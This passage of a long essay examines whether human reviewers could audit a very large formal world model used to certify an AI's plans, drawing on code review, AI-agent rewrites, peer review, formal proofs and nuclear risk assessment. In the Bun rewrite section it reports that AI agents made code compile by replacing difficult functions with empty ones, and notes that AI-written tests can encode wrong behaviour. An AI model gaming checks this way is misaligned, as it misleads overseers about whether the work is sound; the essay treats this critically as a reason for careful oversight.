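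Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller generalised this, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to versions that come from different methods. For readers of two kinds, A and B, the variance becomes a covariance, which measures whether the two kinds find the same errors hard:

```
P(both miss)  =  m̄_A × m̄_B  +  covariance of m_A and m_B
```

A covariance can be negative. Suppose engineers find half of the errors with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and physicians do the reverse. An engineer and a physician together miss only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent, or 900 of the 10,000 errors. Two engineers would miss 4,100, and three would miss 3,650. Real professions don't complement each other so neatly, and some errors, such as a missing "always", may be hard for both. Still, this is a strong reason to choose the second reader of a module from a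 different field. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extended the theory to ways of finding faults in a single program, where repeating one method likewise finds fewer faults than it would if the repetitions were independent.

The classic test of independence supports the theory. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported on 27 programs that students at two universities wrote separately from one specification. Each program decided from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent, and in two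 tests eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from ordinary gaps in knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. Experience didn't prevent shared faults, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

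AI systems share blind spots too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents from several companies. Two or more programs failed together in 429 tests, against 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of these failures to ambiguous or especially hard passages in the specification. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Having several AI systems build a world model separately should therefore remove many errors, though fewer than if their errors were independent.

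The closest evidence about reading is from Panko (1999). In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students searched a spreadsheet for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63 per cent and groups found 83 per cent. If the students had missed errors independently, three of them would have found 95 per cent. Only one group lost an error that a member had already found, so poor teamwork doesn't explain the gap. No group found an error that all its members had missed alone, so the groups' advantage came entirely from pooling.

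We would expect roughly these results if nobody could see 15 per cent of the errors and each student had a 0.74 probability of finding any one of the others. Three readers would then find about 83 per cent of all the errors, and a hundred would find 85 per cent. We can't tell from Panko's data whether the hardest errors were impossible to see or just very difficult. The difference matters a lot for an audit, because more readers would eventually find the errors that were just very difficult.

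Shared blind spots also lead auditors to underestimate how many errors remain. Auditors can estimate the total number of errors, E, from the overlap between two readers. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the readers find a and b errors, with c in common, the estimate is a × b / c. Two similar readers in the example find 5,000 errors each, with 4,100 in common, so the estimate is about 6,100. Together they have found 5,900, so they conclude that about 200 are left, when the actual number is 4,100.

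### Aiming the reading

If errors cluster, auditors can find more of them per hour by first reading the parts where errors are concentrated. One way to look for clusters comes from work on SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary for health records with more than 300,000 medical concepts. Like a world model, it consists mostly of definitions that experts have to compare with reality. Each concept has broader concepts above it and may also be linked to others, as a tissue specimen is to the body part it came from.

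Yehoshua Perl, James Geller and colleagues at the New Jersey Institute of Technology summarise the vocabulary in a much smaller diagram called an abstraction network. A program groups the concepts that have exactly the same kinds of relationships, then divides each group into families, each made up of one general concept and the more specific ones under it. The researchers found more errors in very small families and among concepts that belong to several families at once. Both are plausible warning signs, since a family of two or three may exist only because somebody defined those concepts differently from similar ones, and a concept in several families is harder to define because it combines several meanings.

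A grid model could use the same method. Suppose it has 400 kinds of medical equipment, and all but three are linked to a power source. Those three would form a tiny group, and an auditor would soon notice that one of them is a ventilator. This is a rare case where software can help find omissions. It works only because the other 397 definitions are right. If the modellers had forgotten power sources altogether, nothing would stand out.

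Error rates from such audits mean something different from detection rates for spreadsheets because nobody planted the errors in SNOMED CT. An error is whatever the medical experts who read a concept judge to be wrong. Experts can disagree, and a mistake they all miss isn't counted. A family with a low error rate may be accurate, or it may contain errors that its readers would make too.

Panko argues against reading only the risky parts of a spreadsheet. Complex formulas have a higher error rate than ordinary ones, but there may be tens of ordinary formulas for each complex one, so most of the errors are in the ordinary ones. Suppose a program flags a tenth of the lines in the 10-million-line model, and errors are three times as common in those lines as elsewhere. The flagged lines then contain only 2,500 of the 10,000 errors. Auditors who read only those lines miss at least 7,500 errors,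 and a safety proof may depend on any of them.

Flagging is more useful for deciding which parts of the model extra readers should check. Suppose three people have read the whole model and, for simplicity, that each had a 0.5 probability of finding any given error, independently of the others. Having two more people each read the flagged tenth would take 10,000 hours and find about 234 more errors. Having a fourth person read a random fifth of the model would take the same time and find about 125.

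## What code review in companies and open-source projects achieves

davidad's main evidence that people can review an enormous formal text is Google's codebase. He described it as highly reliable, with several billion lines that had each had at least three reviewers. Google's own account supports him on the amount of labour people can put into review, but not on the number of reviewers. It also gives little reason to think that reading is what makes the code reliable.

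### How Google reviews a change

Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed the records of about 9 million changes that Google's developers reviewed between January 2014 and July 2016. They also interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44. A change usually goes through these steps:

1. A developer edits some code and opens the change in Google's review tool, which displays what is different from the old version.
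2. Programs check the style, look for common mistakes and run the tests related to the change. If one of the required checks fails, the developer has to override it explicitly to go on.
3. The developer sends the change to a reviewer. The tool can suggest people who recently edited or reviewed the same files.
4. The reviewer comments on particular lines, and the developer replies or makes corrections.
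5. The reviewer approves the change. Somebody responsible for that part of the code has to approve it, and so does somebody qualified to judge whether it follows the conventions of the programming language. One person can usually do both.

The median change alters 24 lines, and more than a tenth of changes alter only one line. The median number of reviewers is one, and fewer than a quarter of changes have more. So typically two people have looked at a line when it enters the codebase, its author and a reviewer. The true number may be lower, because the researchers left out changes that had no reviewer and tried to filter out those made by automated processes. Practice may have changed by 2022, and developers also reread old lines when working on nearby code, but neither amounts to three reviews of every line.

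davidad is on firmer ground about labour. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, which for 25,000 people comes to about 80,000 hours a week. The 150,000 hours that three readings of a 10-million-line world model would take are about two weeks of Google's reviewing. A large organisation can clearly find that much time, though Google's reviewers already know the language and usually the code.

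The study also supports keeping patches small. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers made fewer useful comments on larger changes and more on code they already knew. But some of the developers they interviewed disagreed about whether reviews of single changes are the right place to discuss a program's overall design. Reviewers of a world model would have the same problem, since someone who sees 24 lines about ventilator batteries can't easily judge whether the model should have a separate module for home medical equipment.

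### What reviewers look for

One of Google's first employees introduced code review there, mainly to force developers to write code that others could understand. Finding bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit. All 44 developers in the survey agreed that code review at Google was valuable, but when the researchers asked about one recent change, only two said that the reviewer's comments had found a bug. This suggests that an approval at Google mostly means that a second person could follow the code and had no objection to it. The sample is small and some of the changes were trivial, so the survey can't show what share of bugs reviewers catch.

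For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bird and Bacchelli observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and classified 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but only about 14 per cent of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors. Comments about cleaning up the code were twice as common. The reviews also spread knowledge within the team and sometimes led to better solutions.

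Code review spreads knowledge, which would be useful in an audit that gives each expert a single module. Google's developers have seen many more files than they have edited, because they review other people's work. A grid engineer who regularly reviewed patches to the epidemic module might notice that a wave of infection would also affect repair crews.

Adding reviewers has uncertain benefits. Peter Rigby and Christian Bird compared several companies and open-source projects and found that most had settled on two reviewers per change, with further reviewers adding few comments. They concluded that two reviewers find an optimal number of defects. But a third reviewer would also add few comments if most of the remaining errors were ones that reviewers all tend to miss, so comment counts alone can't show whether few defects remain. At Google, changes with more reviewers got more comments, but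 those changes also tended to be larger.

### Review and later defects

A better test is whether reviewed code has fewer defects after release. In 2014 Shane McIntosh and colleagues tested this in three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces, and VTK and ITK, which process scientific and medical images. For each component they measured coverage, the share of changes that anyone had reviewed, and participation, a measure of how much reviewers engaged with changes. After adjusting for other properties of the code, such as its size, they estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per component, and low participation with up to five.

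This was not an experiment, so careful teams may have done both more reviewing and more of everything else. Still, the result suggests that in an audit, a record of the questions reviewers asked and the time they spent would be more informative than a record of coverage. Coverage is 100 per cent if every patch has an approval, even if reviewers approved most of them within a minute.

Reviewers who are told to hunt for errors still miss many. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application. None of them found all the known flaws, and the more experienced ones were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. False reports matter more in a world model, where somebody may need weeks of fieldwork to check a complaint about an electrical transformer's failure rate. All of these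 studies concern honest mistakes, and reviewers should expect to catch fewer deliberately disguised changes.

### Tests, staged release and users

Sadowski and colleagues did not measure how many failures review prevents, and it would be hard to work out how much of Google's reliability comes from review. Human review is only one of several safeguards. At the time of the study, Google also had 110 analysis programs covering more than 30 programming languages. Automated tests have an advantage over human reviewers because a test runs again whenever somebody changes the code it covers, while a reviewer normally reads a change once.

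Companies also release software in stages. A new version first goes to a small share of servers or users, while engineers watch for crashes and slow responses. If something goes wrong, they restore the old version. In the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, Google engineers estimated that roughly 70 per cent of outages came from changes to a live system. They recommended introducing changes gradually, detecting problems quickly and being able to undo the changes. This limited the damage from bad changes that got past every check, so they could still run a reliable service.

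Users report many of the remaining faults. Their reports are also part of the best-known argument for open-source software, whose source code anyone may read. In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. The law is partly about many people running a program, although the short version sounds like a claim about reading code. In Raymond's longer version, the eyes belong to a large group of co-developers and people who test early versions.

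### Many eyes on public code

Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their connections. Running the program gave no sign that anything was wrong. One computer could send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back, but OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a few letters, claim that there were 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys.

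One developer wrote the code containing the Heartbleed flaw, and another reviewed it before it went into OpenSSL. The flaw was in public releases from March 2012 until April 2014, when a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently. Websites worked normally the whole time, and an attack left no trace in ordinary logs. Shellshock, a flaw in the command program Bash, went undiscovered from 1989 until 2014.

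Defenders of Linus's law can reply that hardly anyone had been reading OpenSSL closely, so it never had enough eyes. They are probably right, but that makes the law much less useful, because nobody can tell how many people have read a text from the fact that anyone may read it. An audit can avoid this problem by making named people responsible for each module.

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested a related idea in 2009 on Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a known security flaw as files that fewer had changed. People who change a file may add errors to it, and large, complicated files attract both developers and attackers, so this result doesn't refute Linus's law. But it shows that a long list of contributors is no evidence that a file is safe.

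The same is true of more recent public code. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that Linux fixes about 13 catalogued security flaws a day. It also describes how the uutils project rewrote the basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files in the programming language Rust, and how Ubuntu, a version of Linux, adopted the new versions. Anyone could read this code, but the security firm Zellic still found 113 issues in a two-round audit. In one, a small typing mistake in a command for stopping one program could stop every program the user had permission to stop.

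None of the 113 involved memory safety, where Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes automatically. They were logic errors involving things like file paths and permissions. A proof checker would likewise miss some kinds of error in a world model. Encouragingly, auditors with time and a definite assignment found a great deal that casual readers had not, though the audit doesn't estimate how much the auditors missed.

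### When machines write faster than people read

Nearly all this evidence comes from a time when people wrote code about as fast as others could review it. AI agents can now write code much faster than people can review it. In May 2026, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript with more than 22 million downloads a month, had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines of it from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail, but Sumner is not impartial, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the AI that did the translation.

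GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in about 14.5 weeks. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) reports that the result was 800,000 lines of Rust and says a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before AI agents. The work consisted of 128 proposed changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

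| Project | Lines in one change | Time to read it once at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 24 (median) | 7 minutes |
| AMD | 44 (median) | 13 minutes |
| Lucent | 263 (median) | 79 minutes |
| GitHub's Copilot rewrite | about 6,250 (average) | 31 hours |
| Bun's move to Rust | 1,009,272 (a single merge) | 5,046 hours |

Reading the new Bun would take one person 5,046 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, and nobody did this. Sumner read the guide that told the agents how to translate each pattern, and a table of how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. He also compared much of the new code side by side with the old. He watched the agents' output for problems and changed their instructions when he found them, such as when the agents made the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Two AI reviewers also checked each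 line.

Most of Sumner's confidence in the new code came from Bun's existing tests. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. They were written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of Bun, so they could run on both. Sumner merged the new code only after confirming that the tests were running and that the code passed all of them on every platform. He then let users try it as a preview but did not make it the standard release. The coding tool Claude Code switched to the new version in June.

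The new version of Bun fixed 128 bugs that were still in the last Zig release. It also introduced 19 known faults, all since corrected. In one of them, an agent set the size of a memory block to 64, where the old program used 2,048 or calculated a size for each case. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. A comment next to the 64 marked it as a temporary placeholder, but the error still got past the reviewers and more than a million checks.

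In another fault, the translated code did part of its work inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so it worked only in debug builds. Auditors of a world model should likewise confirm that the model they reviewed is the one the certificate refers to.

GitHub's engineers exposed their code to users more gradually. Engineer's Codex (2026) reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that they replaced one component at a time and put out 135 releases along the way. Stephen Toub, who drove the project, estimated that it took about three weeks of his own time. His colleagues reviewed the work, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines. Reading them once at 200 lines an hour would have taken 4,000 hours.

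Both projects had a great advantage over a world model, because an older program did what the new one was supposed to do. When a test gave different results on the two versions of Bun, somebody could find out why. Even so, tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to write down. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this difficulty in the service that customers' programs use to reach its AI models. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but showing that it matched the old one was harder, since customers often rely on quirks that no test covers. The engineers used the running service as the reference and had teams of agents track down the differences.

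The first world model of its kind has no such predecessor. Modellers could compare its grid module with an existing grid simulator, but the simulator might leave out ventilators too. They could compare most of what is new in the model only with the real world.

### Queues for review

Translations of old code are also easier to judge than new work. In May 2025 Microsoft began testing an AI coding agent on the core of .NET, a widely used programming platform with millions of lines of code. Over ten months the agent proposed 878 changes and the team merged 535 of them, according to a summary by daily.dev. The agent did best at cleaning up and removing code, where 84.7 per cent of its attempts succeeded, and worst at making code faster, where 54.5 per cent did. It was weak at architectural judgment, and reviewing code replaced writing it as the bottleneck.

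Tests made up about two thirds of the lines the agent added, and the team found that such tests can encode incorrect behaviour as correct. If an AI modeller wrongly assumes that a ventilator battery lasts eight hours, it may write that figure into both the model and the test. The test then passes, and a hurried reviewer may take that as confirmation. The expected answer has to come from somebody who knows about batteries or from a measurement of one.

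Volunteers who review contributions to Lean's library mathlib have long been unable to keep up with them, even though Lean checks the proofs. Much of the work left to them is judging whether the definitions are right and whether other people will be able to build on the results. A world model would need more of that kind of judgment because so much of it consists of definitions.

At the busiest point of the Bun project, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that speed they would finish a 10-million-line world model in less than six days, but reading it once would take 50,000 hours. At Google, a developer with a small change typically gets a first response in under an hour, which is possible because the changes are small and the reviewers know the code. To keep that quality of review, an audit would have to make the agents wait or have them write a smaller model, though reviewers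 would be tempted to approve patches faster instead.

### Errors that show themselves only once

Software companies can tolerate imperfect review because they can survive most failures and learn from them. When Bun ran out of space for filenames, a program crashed, somebody reported it, and the developers corrected the limit. The old code had contained a related mistake, which was noticed only because the limit had become low enough for users to reach. Much of the reliability of mature software comes from thousands of repairs like this.

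Engineers would find some errors in a world model in the same way. If the demand formula is wrong, the forecast will be wrong on ordinary days, and they can correct the formula. But if the model leaves out the ventilators, it may still match every measurement until the first long power cut on a cold night. The people harmed by the error will then be the ones who discover it, and if the plan covers a whole country rather than one district, there may be no chance to repair the model and try again.

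Operators can find some of these errors earlier by giving the AI control of one district first and investigating every near miss. Suppose a short power cut in summer stops a patient's ventilator, and a neighbour drives the patient to hospital. Nobody dies and the fault statistics look normal, but an investigator who asks why the patient was there will discover that the model omits ventilators. Staged release helps less if the AI's first serious mistake could be very large, or if the harm occurs only in conditions that didn't arise during the trial.

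Heartbleed is therefore a closer comparison than Google's search engine or mail service. The error caused no visible failures for users to report, so it lasted until somebody looked for it. Without visible failures, Google's review process would amount to one colleague reading 24 lines at a time, mostly to check whether they make sense.

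## What peer review achieves on papers, long proofs and nuclear risk models

Like auditors of a world model, and unlike Google's reviewers, referees of scientific papers usually can't run what they are judging. A journal sends a paper to two or three unpaid referees, who read the whole work and typically spend a few hours on it. They rarely repeat the experiment. If they miss a mistake, someone who relies on the paper may discover it later, for example when a second laboratory gets a different result or a mathematician tries to use a false lemma. Errors in papers that nobody relies on can stay in print permanently.

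### Errors planted in manuscripts

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the British Medical Journal had accepted, added weaknesses in eight areas, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. The experiment mainly tested the effects of anonymity. Hiding the authors' names made no measurable difference to the number of weaknesses found, and neither did asking reviewers to sign their reports. One group did not know it was taking part in a study, and it did no better or worse than the others.

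Sara Schroter and colleagues tested whether training helps. They randomly divided 607 of the same journal's reviewers into three groups, which received a workshop, a self-teaching package or nothing. Over several months they sent everyone the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors. On the second, the two trained groups averaged 3.14 and 2.96, and the untrained group 2.13. Trained reviewers therefore found about one more of the nine major errors than untrained reviewers did, and the improvement in overall review quality had faded by the third paper. In their 2008 analysis, Schroter and colleagues warned editors that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors in how a study relates to its context.

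These rates are about half the rate for spreadsheets, where people find 60 per cent of errors. A referee who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop looking. Stopping early can explain only part of the gap, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. William Baxt and colleagues saw the same pattern in 1998 with an invented drug trial sent to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. Reviewers who wanted to reject the paper found 39 per cent of its major errors, and those who wanted to accept it found 17 per cent. About two thirds of all reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

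An audit would have this problem whenever it counted approvals. If ten physicians read the module on ventilators and seven approve it, those seven probably noticed fewer problems than the three who object, so the objections should count for more than they would in a vote.

### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

Some mathematical proofs are too long for even a determined group of referees to check. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

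The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but that they could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, the editor, wrote to Hales that the referees "have run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published a version of the proof in 2005 anyway. Stopping at 99 per cent is reasonable for a famous theorem, but for a world model the remaining 1 per cent of doubt would be a hundred times the whole allowance in the ARIA formula.

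Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a project to produce a proof that a computer could check in full. The project ran from 2003 to 2014, and its final paper has 22 authors. During that time, Hales and colleagues reorganised the original argument and published a list of errors in it, none of which overturned the result. According to the final paper, people still have to audit a formal proof, but only a small part of this work needs a specialist in the mathematics. Any trained user of the proof software can do the rest, such as running the files and confirming that they produce the claimed theorem.

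The specialist's part includes comparing the formal statement with Kepler's. As Kallel and El Louadi explain, Flyspeck did not define density as a limit over all of space. It used a bound for a finite container, with an error term that becomes negligible as the container grows, so somebody has to confirm informally that the usual conjecture follows. They also describe a slip that a reader named Scharf noticed in 2017, in the argument set out in the blueprint for the formal proof. Write r for the radius of the container and c for a constant. The two versions are

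```
for every packing there is a c such that, for every r:    density ≤ π/√18 + c/r
there is a c such that, for every packing and every r:    density ≤ π/√18 + c/r
```

Hales proved the first statement, where c may depend on the packing, but according to Kallel and El Louadi the second was intended. The difference doesn't affect Kepler's question about infinite space, because c/r approaches zero as r grows, whatever c is for a given packing. But the first statement gives no limit for a container of a particular size, because c might be a million for some packing.

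The same slip in a safety specification could be serious. "For every plan there is a number of days after which the daily risk stays below the limit" sounds much like "there is a number of days after which the daily risk stays below the limit for every plan", but the first would permit a plan that is dangerous for a thousand years.

### Fifteen thousand pages

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is far longer. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as the primes are for whole numbers. The theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, though Scientific American noted in 2015 that some people put the length closer to 10,000 pages.

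Referees read the articles that make up the classification of finite simple groups one at a time, so nobody was responsible for checking the whole proof. Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned much of the work, announced in 1983 that it was complete. But the part about quasithin groups relied on an unfinished, unpublished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof.

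A smaller gap lasted even longer. It began when mathematicians miscalculated the size of the Schur multiplier of M₂₂, one of the sporadic groups. The multiplier determines which larger groups can be built on top of M₂₂. Published papers gave its size as 3 and then as 6, before Pierre Mazet showed in 1979 that it is 12. The wrong value had caused the proof to skip a case, which was missing until Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon supplied it in 2008. Mathematicians had corrected the number without correcting everything that depended on it, and a proof checker is very good at preventing this kind of failure. If an engineer changes a ventilator battery's life from eight hours to two, the checker will reject every proof that relied on the eight-hour figure.

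By then Solomon was also helping to rewrite the proof in one place. He told Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, that the new version would probably fill ten volumes and 6,000 to 7,000 pages. He added that if anybody discovered a new finite simple group, a lot of mathematicians would be "somewhat embarrassed".

On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete proof checked in Lean. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its mathematicians and engineers directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the proof has about 43.1 million lines. Most of the errors this work exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and conditions an author forgot to state. There were also 34 noteworthy deviations that needed resolving, about one for every 440 pages of the original.

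The most substantial flaw concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), describes the flaw. In 1986 John Walter assumed that a certain operation, applied to groups in a particular family, always produces groups in the same family. The agents found that the group PSL₂(49) leads to PSL₂(7), which is outside the family. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Axiom consulted Solomon and Richard Lyons, and the agents proved a new result that let the argument take another route. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that didn't need that result.

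Another flaw was in the work that had closed the quasithin gap. Aschbacher and Smith stated in a lemma that two quantities are always equal, but the agents found a case where one of them is 1 and the equation requires it to be 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality repaired the lemma, but a later step had used the equation and needed repair too.

A separate team from Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick had found similar problems while formalising four of the theorems the classification depends on. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that two classic sources used conflicting definitions, and that human readers had often skipped over small mistakes or corrected them in their heads without noticing.

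The classification survived all this because the errors were in the arguments and the conclusions were right. This may be partly because specialists also tested the conclusions by working through examples and by using the theorem for decades in problems where a missing group would probably have caused trouble. Much of a world model, such as the figure for a ventilator battery's life, would have no such support.

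### Who checked the definitions

Axiom's proof replaced 15,000 pages of argument with a formal statement that people still have to read. The statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of formal mathematics. According to Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti*, AIs write the whole library, following roadmaps that people direct and review, and the AIs' contributions undergo adversarial review.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, examines what the statement depends on. The statement's file imports more than 250,000 lines, of which around 5,600 contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. Most of these groups are not yet in mathlib, the library that experts have checked. As of 12 November, the author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked their definitions carefully.

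The project's credits don't identify a checker either. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and mark eight as mathematical contributors, but don't say who read which definitions. 机器之心 reports that the public repository gives its review status as the team's own assessment. On this evidence, Axiom vouches for the definitions itself. At 50 lines an hour, one expert could read the 5,600 lines in about 112 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work. The blog post came only 17 days after the release, so an independent reader may not have had time.

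According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group matches one on the list. If the formal definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof of it could exist.

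The test can reveal that a mistaken definition left a group off the list, but not that it added one that doesn't belong. With an extra group, everything that ought to be on the list would still be there, and the theorem would still be true. An auditor would need a separate argument to rule out extra groups.

If the modellers forget to include ventilators in a world model, it becomes easier to prove that the grid is safe. Reviewers therefore can't rely on a failed proof to reveal this kind of omission.

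### Knowing what no member has read

For twenty years mathematicians cited the classification of finite simple groups, although probably none had read the whole proof. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat its history as a case study of the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. If a community can know something in this way, perhaps a team of auditors can know that a world model is sound even though each has read only a small part of it.

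Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, distinguish several things people might mean by knowing a theorem. Someone can know that it is correct because an expert said so. Someone can know the proof, in that they understand its shape and can carry out most of the steps. And someone can believe the theorem because they have worked through the proof themselves, by inventing it or following it on paper. One person can hardly have this last kind of knowledge when the proof runs to 15,000 pages, as it does for the classification of finite simple groups. Philosophers have traditionally required a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a single reader can take it in as a whole and so come to know its conclusion. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that the standing of the classification can only be explained socially.

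However, they don't lower the requirements for knowledge. A group knows a theorem if the theorem is correct, the group is committed to it, the commitment has proper support, and the group has no unanswered reasons for doubt ("defeaters"), such as a counterexample or evidence that the proof is faulty.

By those conditions, it is doubtful that mathematicians knew the classification in 1990. The theorem was correct and they were committed to it, but part of its support was an unfinished manuscript. Specialists in the area knew this, but most people who cited the theorem did not. It is hard to say in general whether a doubt held by five members of a community counts as the community's doubt, but in practice a safety audit has to count it. If one engineer suspects that the battery figure is wrong and the people who approve the plan never hear of it, the team has failed to use a reason for doubt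 that it had.

They also discuss whether a proof is convertible, meaning that someone who found a counterexample to the theorem could trace it through the proof to the step that fails. Axiom's proof map and the exactness of Lean make this much easier than it was with hundreds of articles. A world model could be convertible too. After a death that the model had ruled out, investigators could run the real events through it and find the rule that doesn't match them. This would help later patients but not the one who died, which is one reason engineers of dangerous machinery try to find such failures on paper beforehand.

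### Fault trees and the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers have reviewed probabilistic risk assessments for half a century. These assessments estimate how often a plant will have a serious accident and which sequences of events would lead to one. Reviewing them is the closest precedent for auditing a world model for safety, because reviewers have to judge a large causal model that produces a very small probability.

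A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. In the invented example below, a plant loses backup power if both of its generators fail to start or if their shared fuel supply fails.

```
Backup power fails
  OR ── both generators fail
  │       AND ── generator A fails to start     0.02
  │       AND ── generator B fails to start     0.02
  └──── the shared fuel supply fails            0.001
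```

If the generators fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Adding the probability that the fuel supply fails gives about 0.0014. An event tree then works forwards from an event that sets off an accident. If the plant loses its ordinary power once in 20 years, it will be without any power about 0.05 × 0.0014 = 0.00007 times a year, or once in 14,000 years. An analyst who forgot the shared fuel would get once in 50,000 years without making any arithmetic error.

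The first full study of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It analysed two American plants, took about 70 person-years and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A widely read summary compared the danger to the public from a hundred reactors with the danger from meteorites.

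The Commission then asked seven outside experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Their 1978 report praised the method and called the work honest, but found the document "inscrutable". Readers struggled to follow any one calculation from beginning to end, and the panel thought this had made proper peer review very hard. The panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the stated margins of error were, in general, "greatly understated". It also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added little to the risk.

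In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, so the accident revived interest in its method. Readers could learn from the study which failures to worry about, but they could not establish whether its final risk estimate was right, and a safety certificate for an AI's plan would depend on such an estimate.

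### A week of peer review

American nuclear plants now have their risk models reviewed under a standard from two engineering societies, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. A full review normally proceeds as follows:

1. The plant's owner assembles the documents and assesses the model against the standard's requirements, of which there are several hundred.
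2. A team of at least five outside specialists spends at least a week on the review. Nobody may judge work that they did or supervised.
3. The reviewers sample the model. They don't have to check every part against every requirement, but they must look at enough to agree on whether the model meets each one.
4. They record each problem as a finding, which the owner has to resolve, or as a suggestion. They may also record good practices.
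5. The owner corrects the model. Independent reviewers can later confirm that a finding is closed, and regulators can ask about any that remain open when the owner relies on the model for a decision.

A later reader can see what the team questioned and how the owner responded. This is a large improvement on 1978, when reviewers struggled even to trace the calculations. The rule against reviewing one's own work is also worth copying.

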